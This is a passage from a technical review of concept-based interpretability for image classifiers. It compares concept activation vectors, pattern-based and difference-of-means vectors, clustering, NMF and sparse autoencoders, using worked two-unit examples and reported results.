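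What later units do with the activation matters most for superposition, because combining features in one unit is useful only if the network can separate them again. This is hard to test because a later cat unit might combine 4e:55 with units for fur and whiskers whether 4e:55 detects a V or holds several features in superposition. If it detects a V, each of these units supplies something that cats have. Under superposition, the later unit would have to recover the cat from units whose main meanings have nothing to do with cats, and removing one of those units should make the cat harder to tell from whatever else shares its direction.

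## Does a concept vector point at the concept or at something that goes with it?

Each unit has a fixed place in its layer, but a concept vector depends on the pictures and procedure researchers use to compute it. TCAV tests whether the class score rises when an image's activations move slightly along the vector, so the vector should match the change that the concept itself makes to the activations. A linear classifier instead learns the weights that best separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and those weights can point in a different direction.

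### Detecting a concept and adding it

Suppose the activations *x* of a two-unit layer depend on the amount of stripes in a picture, *a*, and the amount of grass, *b*:

x = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1)

Stripes raise only unit 1, by a, while grass raises both units by b, so unit 1 equals a + b and unit 2 equals b. If stripes are the concept, the signal is a(1, 0). The variation in activations caused by grass is a distractor, which means it is unrelated to the concept but affects the weights of a classifier for it.

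| Photograph | a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along (1, −1) | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt on a chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra on grass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain shirt on a chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse on grass | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best weights for a classifier are (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 cancels the grass and leaves exactly *a*. Unit 1 alone is a poor detector because it mixes stripes with grass and has a higher value for the horse than for the striped shirt.

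But adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from (1, −1). A step along (1, −1) is the same as adding two measures of stripes and removing one of grass. If the gradient of the class score is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1 along the classifier's weights, (1, −1), and 1 along the concept's direction, (1, 0). TCAV with the classifier's weights would suggest that stripes lower the score when they raise it.

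Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, calculated how large this error is for two units. They took a concept that affects only unit 1, a distractor that varies along (sin τ, cos τ) with a variance of 1, and independent noise with variance σ² in each unit. If the first weight is 1, the second weight that makes the reading least noisy is

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

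For a distractor at 45 degrees and no other noise, w₂ is −1, as in the example. If σ² is 0.5, w₂ is −0.5, so the weights are closer to the concept's direction. The error disappears if the distractor affects only one of the units, because then the other unit can't be used to cancel it.

The example also shows why a probe's weights can overstate how many units a concept involves. The probe needs two units to detect stripes, although stripes change only one. When Fong and Vedaldi counted the filters that help detect a concept, they may have included some that only cancel distractors.

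### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde and colleagues propose reversing the calculation. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict each unit's activation from the label. If picture *i* has activations xᵢ and label tᵢ, the pattern-based CAV is

h = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / (n σ_t²)

Here x̄ and t̄ are averages over the *n* pictures, and σ_t² is the variance of the labels. Each entry of *h* is the slope of a line that predicts one unit's activation from the label. The calculation treats each unit separately, so no unit gets a weight just to cancel something in another.

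With labels of 0 and 1, the formula reduces to a difference of means, which is the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average activation of pictures without it. In the table, the striped photographs average (2, 1) and the plain ones average (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept's direction.

This works because grass is equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that three in four striped photographs have grass, but only one in four plain ones. The averages become (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the difference is (2, 1), which points partly towards grass. For a model that relies only on grass, with a gradient of (0, 1), the sensitivity to stripes should be 0. The difference of means gives 1 and the classifier's weights give −1, so both are wrong. Averaging removes only distractors that are unrelated to the concept.

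Differences in scale between units can also turn a classifier's weights away from the concept's direction. Suppose a concept raises two units equally, and both the concept's direction and the classifier's weights are (1, 1). If we multiply the first unit's activations by ten, the concept's direction becomes (10, 1), and so does the pattern-based vector. But an ordinary logistic regression divides its weight on that unit by ten, so its weights become (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the concept's new direction. Rescaling the units before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

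### Tests with a known direction

To test real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts that they could add or remove.

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 images of skin lesions | Eight diagnoses | A timestamp printed on 1% of the melanoma images |
| Pediatric Bone Age, 12,611 X-rays of hands | Five age groups | Extra brightness in 20% of one group's images |
| FunnyBirds, 6,000 synthetic images | Ten kinds of bird | The one part that defines each kind, such as a certain yellow beak |

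Researchers made versions of each picture with and without the concept and used the difference in activations as the true direction. In VGG16, pattern-based vectors matched this direction better than the weights of a support vector machine, the usual classifier for CAVs, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The classifier's weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The same trade-off appeared in several ResNet and EfficientNet models.

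The test somewhat favours pattern-based vectors because it defines the ground truth as a difference in activations, which is what those vectors estimate. This definition makes sense for TCAV, which measures what happens when the concept is added. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend the classifier for deciding whether a picture contains the concept.

They also compared TCAV scores on FunnyBirds, where a network has to use the defining part because every other part varies at random, so the score for that part should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, and the classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to it. For ResNet18, all the vectors reached the maximum distance. This measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so it treats a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part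 counts against its own class, the same as a score of 1. Most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new pictures, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed their poorer directions.

The units with the largest weights in the classifier's timestamp vector included some that respond to unrelated things. In the pattern-based vector, the top units mostly responded to the timestamp and made up a larger share of the total weight. At least for this concept, the better direction was also closer to a few individual units.

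Difference-of-means vectors are becoming more common. Wenkmann and Garreau found that they were the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses them because they are less sensitive to outliers and to the choice of examples. It also cuts each concept out of its picture automatically, which removes much of the background that could otherwise affect the vector.

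However, Wenkmann and Garreau also report that different methods produce very similar vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences that Pahde and colleagues found. One possible reason is regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small. As the penalty grows, the weights of many linear classifiers approach the difference of means, so how far a classifier's vector is from the difference of means depends partly on a setting papers seldom discuss.

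### Different layers can give different answers

Nicolson and colleagues studied three further properties of CAVs, starting with whether vectors for the same concept in two layers mean the same thing. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

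Concept vectors in two layers are consistent only if adding the concept in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding it in the later one. This is difficult in a nonlinear network. If a later unit computes max(0, *a* − 2), raising *a* by 1 has no effect when *a* is 0 but raises the output by 1 when *a* is 3, so no single vector added in the later layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if *f*, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats at intervals of v₁, the earlier layer's concept vector. This is very unlikely in practice.

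The researchers measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for stripes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The CAVs were closer to consistent than random vectors were. The researchers then adjusted the later vector to minimize the distance, but it did not reach zero.

Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects, was created to test how this affects TCAV when the right answer is known. Researchers can control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and which properties occur together. In a network trained on Elements, crosses had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for shape were over 93% accurate in every layer. In the ImageNet network, stripes had a positive influence on tigers and leopards in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones.

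Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such disagreements are by counting the layers in which the TCAV score was above the average score for random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of this average and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (6 classes, 16 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Results at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
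| Results at exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

At a score of 0.5, a quarter of the layers give a different result from the rest. Most results are therefore fairly consistent, but a researcher who tests only one layer has a real chance of picking one of the exceptions.

TCAV results for the same concept can differ between layers even though the network is consistent. A small step along the earlier layer's CAV causes a particular step in the later layer, and both change the class score by the same amount. If the TCAV results differ, the later CAV must point in a different direction from that step. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the two vectors capture different aspects of the concept, and recommend testing several layers.

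### Concepts that occur together

A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if pictures containing the second score higher along the CAV than pictures without it. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements to see how this arises. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost the same.

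Even the mild association affected TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on all combinations had high scores only for stripes and triangles. The network that had seen red only on triangles also had a high score for red. This second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use red. They call the high score for red misleading.

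That conclusion is plausible but not certain. In this version of the dataset, every red striped object is a triangle, so the network could use red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Pictures of red striped squares would be a better test.

Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often pointed in partly opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned that an object can't be both, but the random comparison pictures could produce the same result. Suppose a layer has one perfect unit each for red, blue and green, and every picture shows one of the three colours. Red pictures average (1, 0, 0) and random ones average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the difference of means for red is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The vector for blue is (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though the red and blue units are perpendicular.

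Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking that the similarities between vectors for related concepts make sense. This can reveal entanglement but does not remove it. A more direct remedy is to choose pictures in which the two concepts vary independently, such as red and blue triangles and red and blue squares. But if every triangle in the network's training data was red, even a balanced set of pictures may not separate the concepts in its activations.

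### Where the concept appears

Because Kim and colleagues give each position in an activation map its own weights, a CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place score higher than pictures with it in another. They check for this by calculating the length of the vector's weights at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Positions where this norm is near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

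Using the Elements dataset, researchers trained separate CAVs on images with stripes on the left and images with stripes on the right. With ImageNet, they covered parts of the images with grey. In both cases, the CAVs' norms were largest at the positions where the concept had appeared. When the concept could appear anywhere, the norms were even across positions on average, although individual CAVs could still favour some positions.

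Separate vectors for different positions can show whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles on the left, while scores for those on the right were often no different from the scores of random vectors. Researchers who want a vector for the concept in general can flip or shift the example pictures, or use the same weights at every position, as Fong and Vedaldi did.

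### A case from skin cancer

Nicolson and colleagues also tried their checks on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. They used 12 medical concepts labelled by experts, along with three that a model should ignore: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random skin images as negative examples. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. The classifiers for rulers and dark edges reached 80% to 90%.

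The better negative examples created another problem. The vector for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. The vectors did not show this pattern with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors were similar because they shared negative images. Some similarity makes sense, since both vectors point from skin without visible vessels to skin with them. But a vector meant to capture regularity should distinguish the two kinds, and training it on regular against irregular vessels would do that more directly.

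With either set of negatives, many TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores for the medical concepts. A poor vector can therefore produce plausible scores, which is a reason to be cautious about the medical example from Kim and colleagues too.

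The results for rulers were inconclusive. They suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than 1%. For dark borders, the classifier's weights were concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the classifier more accurate but only slightly evened out the weights.

### Changing the probe pictures

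Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different probe datasets. A vector for stripes learned from fabric samples may therefore represent stripes on animals poorly.

Using more pictures from the same source does not solve this. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend one run with as many random pictures as possible, while for stable TCAV scores they recommend several smaller runs. Using more pictures reduces the variation between runs but not a bias that all the runs share. In the grass example, it would make the classifier converge more reliably on (1, −1).

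Retraining the network also adds variation, which made TCAV rankings unstable in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Researchers therefore need several trained copies to draw a conclusion about a kind of network, but not to audit one particular network.

Someone could also choose the pictures to get a particular result. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that a CAV can depend strongly on the pictures without the concept, which are largely arbitrary. They demonstrate a simple attack that exploits this dependence.

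The earlier table shows how such an attack could work with correct labels and without altering the network or the pictures. The striped photographs average (2, 1). If the only plain photographs are horses on grass, they average (2, 2), and the difference of means is (0, −1). With a gradient of (1, 2), the sensitivity to stripes changes from 1 to −2.

An attacker can also alter the concept pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes an attack that slightly changes pixel values, in one example by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attack also works against relative CAVs, such as one that contrasts stripes with dots and zigzags. An auditor can reduce both risks by choosing the pictures independently, publishing them and repeating the test with a second set.

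### When random directions work just as well

Researchers often use concept vectors to build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They keep a trained network fixed, convert its activations into concept scores, and train a new classifier to predict the class from those scores. High accuracy alone does not show that the concepts explain the new model's decisions.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and came close to the original network's. Models with real concept vectors did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

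Two units are enough to show why. Suppose someone chooses the directions (2, 1) and (1, −1) at random and calls the readings "stripes" and "wheels":

"stripes" = 2x₁ + x₂

"wheels" = x₁ − x₂

The final classifier can recover both original activations, because x₁ = ("stripes" + "wheels") / 3 and x₂ = ("stripes" − 2 · "wheels") / 3. It can therefore do anything the original network's last layer did, whatever the readings are called. In a large layer, activations usually vary in far fewer ways than there are units, so fewer random directions than units may be enough to recover them.

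The high accuracy of such a model shows that its concept scores retain enough information for the task, but it is no evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. The concept vectors may still be meaningful. Accuracy can't distinguish good vectors from bad ones, so researchers have to check the concept scores directly.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements to compare the trained final classifier with a fixed rule, in a task with 36 classes where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The fixed rule assigns the correct class whenever the concept scores are correct, but it can't compensate for scores that have the wrong meaning.

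| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy with trained classifier | Class accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
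| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The second row shows the effect of an unsuitable probe dataset. These vectors were 98% accurate on images like those used to train them, so a test on held-out images from the same source would not have revealed the problem. To predict such failures, the researchers propose training another classifier to distinguish the probe images from the task's images by their activations. The more easily it can do this, the less well the vectors should transfer to the task. Across four sets of Elements images, this measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual errors, and it requires no concept labels for the task.

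The last three rows show that the kind of labelling error matters. Random errors largely cancel out because they are unrelated to the activations, but consistent errors do not. If an automatic labeller marks "boat" wherever it detects water, the vector for "boat" will include water. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, often failed to recognise the simple shapes in Elements. Its 85% may look good because each concept is absent from most images.

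A vector can score a concept accurately without pointing in a good direction. The vectors trained with random label errors were 98% accurate, but their average cosine similarity to the reference directions was only 0.02. A vector's accuracy and direction therefore need to be tested separately.

### Which problems do single units avoid?

A unit's direction doesn't come from training on a probe dataset, so it doesn't depend on the choice of negative pictures, the classifier's settings or a random sample. An attacker who can change only the probe pictures can't change the direction either.

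The unit's name is less reliable because it depends on labelled pictures. If Broden contained only red triangles, Network Dissection could not distinguish a unit that detects red from one that detects triangles. A name can also be wrong for other images, as Gale and colleagues found for GoogLeNet's supposed bus unit. Someone could also manipulate the labelled pictures to change a unit's name without changing what the unit does.

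Distractors also affect single units, but in a different way. Grass affects unit 1, and removing its effect requires combining unit 1 with unit 2, as a classifier can. Changing unit 1 alone is the right way to add stripes only because stripes affect no other unit in this example. If a concept affects several units, changing just one of them reproduces only part of the concept's effect.

In a convolutional layer, a unit uses the same weights at every position, so it doesn't pick up the spatial bias of a probe dataset. Its effect on the class can still depend on position, because later layers may treat the left and right of its activation map differently. Two units labelled "striped" in different layers can also have opposite effects on the same class, and a unit doesn't automatically have a counterpart in another layer or in a retrained network.

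The random-direction result also applies to units. If a model predicts the class from all the units in a layer, swapping the units' labels doesn't change its accuracy, so researchers have to test the labels separately, as they do with concept vectors.

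## Can concept directions be found without naming the concepts first?

Network Dissection and linear probes can find only concepts that someone has already labelled. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may choose the wrong ones to test. When they searched Inception v3 for concepts automatically, the most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. A researcher testing a list of guesses could easily have left jerseys out, even though they appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs the team checked.

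Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that the main methods for finding concepts without labels all solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each row of A holds one image's activations. The columns of the dictionary D are the directions, and each row of Z, called a code, lists how much of each direction the image contains. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D.

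| Method | Restriction | Assumption about activations |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each image uses exactly one direction | They form separate clumps |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | All directions are perpendicular | Concepts vary along perpendicular axes |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z and D contain no negative numbers | Concepts add to activations and never subtract |
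| Sparse autoencoder | Each image uses only a few directions | An image shows few of the many possible concepts |

### Clustering pieces of images

In their method, ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 photographs from each class and segmented each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. They resized every segment to fill the network's input, then used K-means to group segments whose activations in a late layer were close together. They discarded segments far from the centre of their group and computed a TCAV score for each group.

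ACE assumes that a concept fits inside an image segment, as *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) points out, so it could find a wheel but probably not the symmetry of a building. The groups of segments it finds are coherent. Thirty people picked the odd segment out of six correctly 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for Broden's labelled concepts, although ACE had an advantage because it had already discarded the worst-fitting segments.

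Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, criticise ACE for putting each segment in only one group, for losing information when it discards segments, and for filling the space around a segment with a plain colour, which can distort the activations. They use rectangular crops instead, since modern networks often train on crops anyway, and replace clustering with NMF:

(U, W) = arg min ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

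For *n* crops, *p* units and *r* concepts, W is a *p* × *r* matrix whose columns are the concept directions. U is an *n* × *r* matrix, and each row gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, with two units, the columns of W could be (2, 1) for wheels and (0, 1) for windows.

| Crop | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Wheel amount | Window amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
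| Wheel and two windows | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

K-means would assign the last crop to a single group, while NMF can describe it as a sum. But the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are just the two units, would also reproduce the table perfectly. We therefore learn something new from NMF only when it uses fewer directions than the layer has units. NMF also requires activations that are never negative, so it can't be used on many newer networks.

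CRAFT factorises the activations of images that the network assigns to the same class, including those it misclassified. For a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 called a "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. If a concept is hard to understand, Fel, Picard and colleagues take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's parts separately.

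### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations through a bottleneck of a peculiar kind: the middle may be wider than the layer, but only a few of its entries can be active at once. The encoder turns activations *a* into a code *z*, and the decoder turns the code back into approximate activations *â*:

z = max(0, W_encᵀ(a − b))

â = W_decᵀz + b

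Training adjusts both sets of weights and the constant *b* to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises large codes, with λ setting the balance. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries of the code. Each row of W_dec is a direction in activation space.

The earlier layer with two units and three features shows why the penalty is needed. Its features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which sum to zero. The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds an image of A perfectly, but so does (2, 1, 1). The penalty is λ for the first code and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one that uses A alone. PCA could not recover these three features, because its directions must be perpendicular and a layer with two units has room for only two such directions.

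Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with versions of NMF on four large vision models, including DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately, but this does not show that their directions correspond to concepts.

### Scoring directions against units

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another network. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, they compared the 256 units with an equal number of directions found by K-means. Scores are negative on an arbitrary scale, and higher is better. K-means averaged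 −0.0159, the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, and the units scored lower than both.

The score uses only the top five images, so it does not directly reward directions for being active less often. It may still favour K-means, which groups similar activations. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and clusters even in untrained networks, so at least some of the difference does not come from training.

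The choice of an early layer also matters. The researchers had checked LPIPS against people's judgements of which images activate a unit, and agreement was highest in early layers, at 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The advantage of K-means was largest when they measured similarity by colour and smallest when they measured it by object class, so the experiment is better evidence about colours than about objects such as dogs and cars.

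Klindt and colleagues added together every pair of units in the layer and found that most sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair. A good fraction scored higher, however, and the potential gain was largest for units with low scores.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, started from units instead and tried to split those that respond to more than one concept. For a unit in a late layer of Inception v3, they took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by their activations across all 2,048 units, and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced a separate direction for each. It produced only one direction for unit 16, which responds to elliptical shapes.

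Images in a group were much closer to their own direction than to the unit's axis, but the comparison almost guarantees this result. The direction is the average of those same images, whereas the axis reflects only one of the 2,048 activations. If an image activated every unit equally, its cosine similarity with any single axis would be only 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. The number of directions also depends on a distance setting. For unit 1, one setting produced separate directions for scuba divers and other underwater scenes, while a looser setting produced a single underwater direction.

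### Are sparse autoencoders cleaner than CLIP's own units?

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the two in CLIP, using a score for the similarity of the images that activate a unit or code entry. The score is a weighted average of the similarity between every pair of images, as measured with DINOv2. Each pair's weight is the product of the two images' activations, which are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores in CLIP's last layer for a nested type of autoencoder, described below.

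| | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLIP's own 768 units | 0.0135 |
| Autoencoder with 768 entries | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder with 4 times as many | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder with 64 times as many | 0.13 |

When the autoencoder had as many entries as there were original units, about 90% of its entries scored higher than those units. However, the comparison does not control for sparsity, since only about 20 of the autoencoder's entries are active for each image, while all 768 original units are.

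This difference could account for much of the gap. Suppose a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 for koalas, which appear in 1% of photographs, and about 0.5 for nearly everything else. Pairs of koala photographs would make up only 0.04% of the total weight, so the score would be close to the similarity of two random photographs. Subtracting 0.5 and replacing negative values with zero would leave only the koala pairs and give the unit an excellent score without changing its direction.

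The results fit this explanation. The original units averaged 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.0004, which would be surprising if the score mainly reflected what each unit detects. Among autoencoders with 16 times as many entries as units, the average score fell from 0.37 with one active entry per image to 0.07 with 50. The sparsest autoencoder scored higher but reconstructed only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 75% for the densest. A fairer baseline would give each unit a threshold, as Network Dissection does, so that the unit is active as rarely as an autoencoder entry.

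The size of the gap also depends on the model used to measure similarity. With a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the units averaged 0.48 and the equally wide autoencoder averaged 0.59. The autoencoder's score fell from twelve times the units' score to about 1.2 times, although the difference between them shrank only from 0.15 to 0.11.

The score matches human judgments fairly well. In 1,000 questions, people compared the 16 most activating images for two units or entries, and 79% of the time they chose the set with the higher score as more focused. This fell to 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1. These answers support using the score to rank units and entries, but they don't remove the problem with weaker activations, because people saw only the top images.

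### One direction to read a concept, another to write it

In the invented layer with stripes and grass, the best direction for detecting stripes was (1, −1), but adding stripes moved the activations along (1, 0). A sparse autoencoder also has two directions for each entry of its code, one in the encoder for computing the entry from the activations and one in the decoder for writing it back, but both are trained to rebuild the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn such pairs without labels or rebuilding the activations. The decoding direction *w* measures how much of a concept is present, and the encoding direction *s* is the change the concept makes to the activations.

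They begin with a set of linear classifiers that act on image patches. Training pushes each patch to belong clearly to a few classifiers, and prevents any classifier from accepting too few patches or too many. The weights of each classifier are a decoding direction. The encoding direction comes from how the activations *x* vary with the classifier's reading:

s = cov(x, w · x) / var(w · x)

The calculation uses only patches that the classifier accepts, because mutually exclusive concepts would otherwise distort it. In the earlier layer with one unit each for red, blue and green, *s* for red would have negative weights on the blue and green units if the calculation used all patches. Among red patches alone, only the red unit varies with the amount of red, so *s* is (1, 0, 0).

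Doumanoglou and colleagues also shift an image's activations to a point where every concept classifier is at its decision boundary, and train the directions to make the network's class prediction there as uncertain as possible. One version of their method makes each decoding direction perpendicular to the encoding directions of other concepts, so that adding one concept does not change the reading of another.

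To test this version against known answers, they generated artificial activations with eight units, three concepts and two distractors. Each image had two patches with one concept each, and each of the three classes was a different pair of concepts. The method recovered all three concepts with an IoU of 1, and the encoding directions matched the true ones. Without the perpendicularity condition, the classifiers still separated the concepts, but the average error in estimating how much of each concept was present rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the encoding directions became less accurate.

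Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that PCA, NMF and K-means could not have solved this example, because the true directions were not perpendicular and had negative entries. They did not run the other methods to check. The test also favoured their own method, because they generated the data with the linear model it assumes.

Real networks have no known concept directions to compare with, so the researchers tested whether the decoding and encoding directions in each pair belong together. They changed the pixels of an image containing a concept to increase the decoding direction's reading, and recorded which way the activations moved. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement.

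They then compared the decoding directions with an equal number of the layer's own units, using Network Dissection to label both. The table gives results for the last convolutional layer of five networks, using the version of the method that did best on most of these measures. Precision is the share of accepted patches that show the labelled concept. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks patches with the concept above patches without it, regardless of the threshold.

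| Network | Number of each | Precision: units / learned | Average precision: units / learned | Detectors active per patch: units / learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.51 | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 5.4 / 1.7 |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 10.3 / 2.4 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
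| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 11.2 / 3.2 |

The learned detectors were active less often, which can raise precision by itself. But they also had higher average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so this result is better evidence for learned directions than the CLIP scores. The comparison slightly favors the learned detectors, because the method learned from Broden images, without their labels, and the test used other images from Broden. In VGG16, the learned detectors did only very slightly better.

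In ResNet-18, 407 of the learned directions matched a concept by Network Dissection's usual cut-off, compared with 414 of the 512 units. However, the learned directions covered more distinct concepts, 264 compared with 204 for the units.

### Would a second run find the same directions?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained the same sparse autoencoder four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. Each run produced a dictionary of concept directions. They paired each direction in one dictionary with one in another to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible, but it reached only about 0.5. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no close counterpart in another, where its best match had a similarity of 0.58.

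They suggest that, as a rough approximation, half of the concepts reappear in a second run and half are new, but an average cosine similarity of 0.5 can't establish that alone. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had a partner 60 degrees away, in which case none of the concepts would have reappeared intact. Either way, a researcher who reports what one dictionary contains may be reporting concepts that a different random seed wouldn't produce.

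Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

This keeps directions out of parts of activation space where there are no images. The resulting dictionaries were about as stable as those from the older methods. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from the averages, also reconstructed the activations as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders did.

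Directions must be stable across runs to count as facts about the network, but a method can also make the same mistake every time. In the layer where stripes add (1, 0) and grass adds (1, 1), suppose every striped photograph contains at least as much grass as stripes. No weighted average of those photographs' activations points along (1, 0); the closest possible direction is (2, 1). The strict version would then return a mixture of stripes and grass on every run.

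Units don't change between such runs, because their axes are fixed in the trained network.

### Splitting, naming and curved concepts

A larger dictionary may split a concept instead of adding a new one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues list overly specific features among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, and the penalty on the code helps to explain them. Suppose a beagle's activations are the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "beagle" direction, each of length 1. The penalty is 2λ if the code uses both directions, but only √2 λ, or about 1.4λ, if it uses a single direction that combines them. If the dictionary has room for a combined direction for every breed, the general "dog" direction may disappear.

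One response is the nested autoencoder in the CLIP study, called Matryoshka after the Russian dolls. Training requires the first few entries to rebuild the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which encourages the early entries to stay general. On photographs of plants and animals, the top images for the last group of entries added showed more closely related species than those for the first group. However, the second group was broader than the first.

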